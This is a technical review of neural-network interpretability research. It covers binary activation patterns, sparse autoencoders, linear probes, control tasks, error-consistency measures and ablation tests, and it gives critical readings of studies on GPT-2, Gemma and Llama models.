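*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) tested whether neurons' on/off states reveal which tokens need nonlinear processing. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Balogh fitted the best linear function from the feed-forward block's inputs to its outputs. The distance between a token's real output and this linear prediction measured how much the token needed the nonlinearity. The main analysis used 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a neuron as on if its GELU output was above 0.1, which corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.18.

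In the last layer, seven neurons were usually on for tokens with small remainders and off for tokens with large ones. Neuron 2123 did the opposite. The table groups tokens by how many of the seven were on. The last column shows how much perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, rose when Balogh removed the layer's feed-forward output.

| Of the seven, on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Average output length | Rise in perplexity |
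|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

Seven bits indicate how much the layer matters for a token. Neuron 2123 also indicates this but does not cause it, because setting its output to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

Balogh also describes neuron 2123 as 93–98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, which sounds stronger than it is. Among tokens that activate at least one of the two neurons, the figure is the share that activate only one. For neuron 2, one of the seven, it is 95.7%, but two independent neurons with the same respective activation rates would score 89%. Neuron 2 is on for about a third of the tokens that activate neuron 2123.

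Balogh chose eight neurons whose states best separated tokens with slightly above-average remainders from those with the smallest, and read their patterns as if-then rules. If neuron 2821 is on and the other seven are off, the token is typically a function word such as "the", "and" or "is". This pattern was 41 times as common in the first group of tokens as in the second. If neuron 2600 is also on, the token is often a pronoun such as "he" or "it". The "then" part of each rule names a correction, such as "apply function word correction", but Balogh based these names on the tokens, not on measurements of what the layer does to them.

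Logistic regression on these eight neurons predicted whether a token was in the quarter with the largest remainders. It was right 79.2% of the time with bits and 78.8% with real values, so converting the values to bits did not reduce accuracy. However, both results were only about four percentage points better than always answering "no", which would be right about 75% of the time. Real values were better for predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for bits. Balogh concludes that the layer makes binary decisions about continuous signals, and that both the decisions and the signals matter.

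Two controls support the claim that training produced this structure. In 1,000 trials, Balogh replaced the eight neurons from the first analysis with random ones, seven often on and one rarely on. As more of the original seven switched on, neuron 2123 went from almost always on to almost always off, a range of 94 percentage points. The largest range in any random group was 53.5 points. This is a lenient test, because Balogh had picked the original neurons out of 3,072 for their large shifts. In the second control, a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights, neuron 2123 was on for about 78% of tokens however many of the seven were on, and output length did not vary. This control apparently used the same neuron numbers, which don't identify corresponding neurons in a network with different weights. A stricter control would search the untrained network for the eight neurons that show the pattern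 most strongly.

Balogh found no clear switching in GPT-2 Medium and only a weak trend in GPT-2 Large, but checked only the neurons with the same index numbers as those in GPT-2 Small. The larger models may have switching neurons elsewhere, or, as Balogh suggests, only small models may need sharp switching. The evidence therefore comes from one small, old model. Nobody has validated the neuron labels, such as "general punctuation", or tested gated neurons.

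### Circuits of individual neurons

A simple model that uses a language model's activations as features would be easier to build if each task depended on a small set of neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for such sets, called circuits, in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested subject–verb agreement, such as whether "The secretaries near the cars" continues with "have" or "has".

They ranked neurons by their effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and replaced all the others with their average values. Suppose the difference is normally 4 and falls to 0 when every neuron has its average value. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1, counting a neuron once for each token at which it was kept. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons per token.

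Earlier comparisons had found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. These comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer, where a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method removed the remaining difference in size.

These circuits keep their neurons' real values, so they show where to look for useful bits but don't show that bits alone are enough. The test sentences also follow only four templates. A rule with 200 conditions would be very hard to read.

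Grouping the neurons could shorten the description. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) approximates each token's neuron outputs as a weighted sum of neuron groups, with no negative weights. This method, too, depends on the magnitudes of the outputs. Several groups can be present at one token, which addresses the main weakness of clustering whole patterns. The groups for the days of the week shared a core of neurons and differed in a few others, much like the overlapping codes that Adler and colleagues found in small networks. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the groups detected concepts about as well as sparse autoencoders did and were better at steering the model's text towards a concept.

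### The active features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations for one token as a much longer list of feature values. Its encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature and applies an activation function that sets most of these sums to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each active feature's value by that feature's vector and adding up the results.

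The three common activation functions are ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. *SplInterp* (2025) defines JumpReLU as keeping only sums above a threshold. TopK keeps the k largest sums. For the sums 3, 1, 2 and −1, ReLU produces the pattern 1110. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 and TopK with k = 2 both produce 1010.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that, once the list of active features is fixed, all three compute a linear function plus a constant. The list is therefore an activation pattern in the strict sense, with one linear function for each pattern. But the pattern belongs to the autoencoder's encoder, and its regions divide the possible activations of one layer, not the possible texts. Nothing in the language model itself switches when a token's activation crosses from one region to another.

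### Bits, real values and linear probes

A classifier for whole texts needs one list of features per text, so it has to combine the patterns of all the tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) add up each feature's values over all tokens and convert the total to a bit, which is 1 if the total is above 1 and 0 otherwise. A feature with a value of 0.3 on each of four tokens gets a 1, while a feature with a value of 0.9 on a single token gets a 0 even though it was active.

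Gallifant and colleagues used logistic regression on these bits to detect toxic text in several languages, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90. The usual baseline, a linear probe, is logistic regression on the model's raw activations, and it scored 0.80 to 0.85. The comparison favors the bits, however, because they summarize the whole text, while the probe used only the last token's activations. In a broader comparison that included training on one language and testing on another, a small selection of features scored higher on average than the full set of bits.

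In their comparison of bits with real values, bits from all the features did about as well as the best selection of real-valued features, but converting such a selection to bits could reduce performance. Outside language models, *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) found that very wide, sparse codes lost no classification accuracy when reduced to bits, while dense ones lost about 0.4 percentage points.

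Gallifant and colleagues also used a classifier to predict whether a version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Features from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B worked nearly as well as the larger model's own. This result is useful for monitoring, but it suggests that the classifier measures the question's difficulty more than what happens inside the larger model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of probe only the last token. On 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from five methods that used raw activations, then from those five plus probes on real-valued autoencoder features. The feature probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no average improvement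 with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, which avoids the label noise that might explain sparse autoencoders' weaker results on other datasets. Linear probes on the raw activations detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The probes had the advantage of training on the correct answers, but the gap still shows that the autoencoder lost information present in the activations.

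The evidence is more favorable for a large model. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an autoencoder with 512,000 features on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on each feature's highest value in the text outperformed probes on raw activations. However, the encoder's sums worked equally well before the activation function set most of them to zero, so the gain did not come from which features were on or off. For cases where extra computing time is available, Tillman and Mossing recommend asking the model about the text and probing the resulting activations.

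GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. The evidence on binarized features covers only models with up to 9 billion parameters, the size of the largest Gemma model that Gallifant and colleagues tested.

### Classifiers that people can inspect

If features rarely improve accuracy, the better reason to use them is that people can understand them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors for AI-written text from sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded each feature's highest value in the text and had a language model describe the feature. They kept only features whose descriptions predicted their strength with a rank correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a logistic regression that gives many features a weight of zero.

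The table shows F1 scores on familiar texts and on two collections of unfamiliar ones. For the last row, the researchers trained Gemma itself as a detector and then fitted the autoencoder to it.

| Detector | Familiar | Unfamiliar, COLING | Unfamiliar, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation statistics | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features, existing autoencoder | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
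| Features, autoencoder adapted to the texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Features of the trained detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The method in the last row largely reproduces the trained detector, including its weakness on the unfamiliar COLING texts. The adapted autoencoder does much better on those texts, possibly because it uses the original Gemma, which never specialized in the training texts. The comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the original Gemma's raw activations, which would settle this.

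Reading the features was most useful where accuracy was suspiciously high. Every trained detector recognized AI-written peer reviews almost perfectly. One of the strongest features responded to double colons after bold section headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews. Another responded to "seem" or "seems" in opinions, which appeared in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI reviews. Such features are nearly binary, and a user can decide whether a detector should rely on them.

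To check the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. For peer reviews, the resulting change in the detector's score had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 with the feature's calculated importance. For the more varied COLING texts, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62. Descriptions also tend to be too broad. In an informal check, about half were exact, and the others also covered cases where the feature stayed off.

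Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use features to study an existing classifier instead of building a new one. Their tool, SAEfarer, counts a feature as on for a text if at least one token activates it. For a model that sorts news articles into four topics, this gives each article a pattern of 6,144 bits. A user can rank the features by how often the model makes a certain mistake when each is on, such as labelling a technology article as business. Each ranking is in effect a search for rules with a single condition, and with 6,144 candidates some will match the errors by chance. Five doctoral students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful, but some found features they couldn't interpret.

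### Binary autoencoders

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a feature can have a clear meaning at high values but not at low ones, so its value may carry information that its description misses. A binary autoencoder prevents this by restricting each feature to 0 or 1. A sigmoid supplies the gradients during training, as in the penalty experiment described earlier.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested binary features mainly on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Binary features had better descriptions on average than real-valued ones but approximated the layer less accurately. Some binary features were on for more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no real-valued feature was on for more than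 10%. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were on, the real-valued ones had slightly better descriptions. They suspect that information real-valued features hold in low values had moved into these very frequent binary features.

The table shows how well a few features could identify concepts, averaged over three training runs.

| Layer | Real values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
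| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 |

Quirke and colleagues write that bits did worse on this test before further training, but these scores were already better for bits in three of the four layers.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, penalize the overly frequent features directly. For each feature, their loss includes the term −p log₂ p, where p is the share of a batch in which the feature is on. A feature that is on half the time adds 0.5, and one that is on 1% of the time adds about 0.07. Another term penalizes features that tend to switch together.

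In layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, this method produced 3,882 features with at least partly correct descriptions, compared with 2,540 for a TopK autoencoder of the same width. Its average description score was lower (0.36 versus 0.44), which Cho and colleagues attribute to complex features that are hard to put into words. In layer 5, the TopK autoencoder had both more such features and a higher average score.

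The method can also combine several bits into one graded value before decoding. A continuous property, such as a color, needs several features if each is only on or off. Using four bits per value reduced the reconstruction error in layer 11 from 0.0110 to 0.0066, but it also reduced the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841.

*ISBC* (2026) applies binary coding to whole documents. A pretrained model first converts each document into an embedding, a single list of numbers. ISBC then learns a sparse binary code from which it can rebuild that list. Each document has one pattern, so there is no need to combine the patterns of its tokens.

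## Testing whether a downstream model describes the network

If a decision tree correctly predicts the class of 95% of test images from a network's activation patterns, the network may have learned what separates the classes. Alternatively, the classes may already have been easy to separate in the pixels, or the activation patterns may preserve enough of the image for the tree to learn the classification itself. A few comparisons can help distinguish these explanations.

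| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Same learner on the raw inputs | whether the inputs already had the property in an easy form |
| Same learner on an untrained copy's patterns | how much random neurons contribute |
| Same learner on real-valued activations | how much the bits lose by leaving out magnitudes |
| Same learner with shuffled labels | whether the learner memorizes, or test data leaked into training |
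| Agreement on the network's mistakes | whether the learner follows the network or the correct labels |
| Switching the chosen neurons | whether the network uses them |

The untrained copy is often a harder baseline to beat than the raw inputs. Logistic regression can't solve exclusive-or from the two inputs, but it may be able to from random neurons that combine them. The θ/π formula predicts distances between patterns in a random layer, but the learner's score has to be measured. In *SAEBench* (2025), linear probes were 94% accurate on a trained language model's activations and 84% accurate on those of a randomly initialized one.

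With shuffled labels, accuracy on new images should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. A clearly higher score suggests a leak, such as the same image appearing in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on the training images shows how much the learner can memorize. For example, a tree with no depth limit can fit any labels if every image has its own pattern.

### Control tasks

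A probe is a downstream model that predicts some property from a network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter version of label shuffling. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on the control task in new sentences only by recognizing words and remembering their tags.

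They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well, but the one with 1,000 neurons could have done much of it by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because words are easier to identify there.

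*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective by the paper's other evidence. The paper questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe, since the score also depends on the activations, from which the probe has to identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number rises if the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule.

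A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position. For clothing images in which most boots are dark, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among images of similar brightness.

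### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Any accurate learner will usually agree with a network that is usually right, so the network's mistakes are more informative. In an example with invented numbers, a network and two trees each classify 1,000 test images into ten classes with 95% accuracy.

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both network and tree right | 912 | 940 |
| Only the network right | 38 | 10 |
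| Only the tree right | 38 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 4 |
| **Fidelity on all images** | **91.7%** | **97.6%** |
| **Fidelity on the network's 50 mistakes** | **10%** | **72%** |

Tree 1 correctly classifies 38 of the 50 examples the network gets wrong. It is a good classifier, but it would mislead anyone who used it to find out why the network fails. Training a tree on the correct labels can easily produce this result. A tree meant to describe the network should be trained on the network's predictions, including the wrong ones. If the network makes no training errors, as in Mouton and Davel's experiments, its predictions on the training data are identical to the correct labels, so the mistakes have to come from held-out data.

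Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, provide a way to correct for agreement by chance. Two classifiers with accuracies p and q that make their errors independently will both be right or both be wrong on a share

c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of inputs. For two accuracies of 95%, c is 0.905. If the observed share is o, their measure of error consistency is κ = (o − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same inputs. Tree 1 has o = 0.924 and κ = 0.20, and tree 2 has o = 0.980 and κ = 0.79.

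This measure does not account for which wrong answer each classifier gives, so it does not replace fidelity on errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) also points out that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the classifiers is perfect, however good the other is. Both measures are imprecise when there are few errors. With 5 matches out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for tree 1's fidelity on errors runs from about 3% to 22%.

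Tree 2 could make the same mistakes as the network without working like it. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks with different architectures tend to fail on the same images, so tree 2 might have learned which images are hard for any network. To test this, tree 2's mistakes could be compared with those of a second network trained from a different random start. If they matched equally well, the original match would be little evidence that tree 2 describes the first network in particular.

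### Information the network doesn't use

A learner can recover a property from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with three input numbers and three hidden neurons. One neuron computes the sum of the first two inputs, another computes the sum of all three, and the last copies the third input. The output depends only on the neuron with the full sum. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs perfectly, but changing the neuron that computes it would not change the output.

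Trained networks also keep information their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. For one type of network, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences about 82% of the time, the same as when the training data included both tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks learned these from scratch, accuracy fell to 61–64%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial task, the networks even retained information about whether the researchers had inserted a letter at random.

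Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on the last layer of the language model BERT and removed the directions the probes relied on, repeating this until new probes failed. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, which it did with about 94% accuracy before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

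| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

When BERT could see the word, information about phrase starts was easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing this information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information may matter slightly, or BERT may use it mainly in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how important that property is to BERT's predictions, but they tested only six properties.

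Interventions have to be checked too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that an intervention should completely remove the property being tested and leave other properties unchanged. If it also removes something else, a drop in performance is weak evidence that the network uses the tested property.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B by how closely they aligned with a probe that detects true statements, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

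The 27% figure is the most favourable one. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the three rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. They also chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which made a larger effect likely. Even so, the probe's own features did far better than random ones, which suggests that probing can narrow the search for features the model uses.

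### Switching the neurons in a rule

The same kind of test works for a tree built on activation patterns. Suppose the tree classifies an image as a shirt if neurons 1 and 2 are on, and as a boot if only neuron 1 is on. We can test this by setting neuron 2's output to zero on images of shirts and running the remaining layers. If the tree describes how the network classifies images, many of the classifications should change to "boot". To switch a neuron on, we can reasonably set its output to its average when on. We should compare the results with those from switching random neurons that are on equally often.

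Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off neurons one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity, a measure of how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. The rank correlation was only 0.095 on MNIST. For the channels of a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less.

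Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that switching off a channel can have large effects on single classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. In a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place, they switched off a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points for bedrooms and 23 points for youth hostels. A test of a downstream model's rule about shirts should therefore measure the change in accuracy for shirts.

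Redundancy can hide effects as well. If three neurons carry the same information, switching off any one of them may change nothing, so it helps to switch off groups. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. A CIFAR-10 network lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when selectivity fell nearly to zero. Networks can evidently classify well without neurons that each respond selectively to one class, but this doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective neurons it has.

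### Neurons with several meanings

A tree can pass all these tests and still be hard to interpret, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If neuron 7 is on for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, the condition "neuron 7 is on" has no single meaning. A second neuron can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If neuron 8 responds to cars and trucks, then having both neurons on suggests a car. Labelling each neuron separately would miss this, because the rule is clear only when its conditions are read together.

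People often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is risky for on/off features. If a neuron is on for 3,000 of 10,000 images, the top 20 are the most extreme cases and make up less than 1% of the images that turn it on. A fairer check would be to draw random images from both the "on" and "off" groups and ask someone to sort them using only the label.

A label can pass this check without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from its strongest examples, then used the description to predict where the feature was active. In larger models, these predictions scored similarly for trained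 and random weights. But features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, and such features, like one that detects the word "the", are easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. Features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few features, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training could still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. The results show that high scores are weak evidence of meaningful features,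 but they don't show that trained features are meaningless. *SAEBench* found that autoencoders for a trained language model did much better than those for a random model on most tests that used labelled concepts.

### Limiting false discoveries

Searching thousands of features for ones that predict a label will turn up some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits these false discoveries with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features:

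1. Generate a copy of each feature so that the copies have the same correlations as the originals, without using the labels.
2. Train one logistic regression on the originals and copies together.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Keep the features whose scores reach a threshold t.

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many useless ones score t or higher. The method picks the smallest t for which

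(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t)

is no more than the chosen false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to 512 very active features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the method kept the 129 features that scored at least 0.158, of which about 13 or fewer should be false on average. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since a twelfth would have raised the estimated false discovery rate to 13/129, just over 10%.

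The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, but sparse autoencoder features are often exactly zero, so the 10% limit is only approximate here. On/off patterns would need copies made of 0s and 1s. The paper also describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method can't show this because it limits false discoveries, not missed ones. It may miss two nearly identical features because neither adds much to the other. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for training data. A selected feature is associated with the label, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

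### Comparing separately trained networks

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, swapping the two neurons of network B changes both bits of the pattern for the input (0.9, 0.1), from 10 to 01. A layer of 40 neurons has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, so the Hamming distance between patterns from two separately trained networks is meaningless.

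We can compare two networks using the distances between activation patterns within each one, because reordering the neurons doesn't change those distances. If the same images have similar patterns in both networks, the networks group the data in similar ways. We could also match each neuron in one network with the most similar neuron in the other, but a good match may not exist. For example, networks A and B give the same answers, but their neurons switch at different points.

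In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how often features recur across autoencoders trained on different amounts of data. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They matched features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder vectors. A feature has a consistent counterpart if both matchings give it the same partner, and is strictly shared if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a whole batch.

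| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The smaller autoencoder runs often rebuilt the activations almost as well as the largest one, so good reconstruction doesn't mean the same features will appear again. Finding a consistent counterpart for a feature is also weak evidence. In one moderately aligned pair, one feature's description was about medical words and the other's was about mathematics and code.

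Even these figures may overstate the agreement between fully independent runs. In two of the three example pairs, both features have the same index number, which would be extremely unlikely by chance among thousands of features. The autoencoders probably started from the same random weights, which may explain some of the agreement. The study also has no second 500-million-token run from different random weights, which would show how much agreement to expect when the amount of data is the same.

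All these autoencoders take activations from the same frozen language model. The neurons of separately trained networks can differ too. To find out whether a rule about "neuron 66" reflects something more general, researchers would have to train several networks, build a tree for each and check whether the same kinds of images end up on the same branches.
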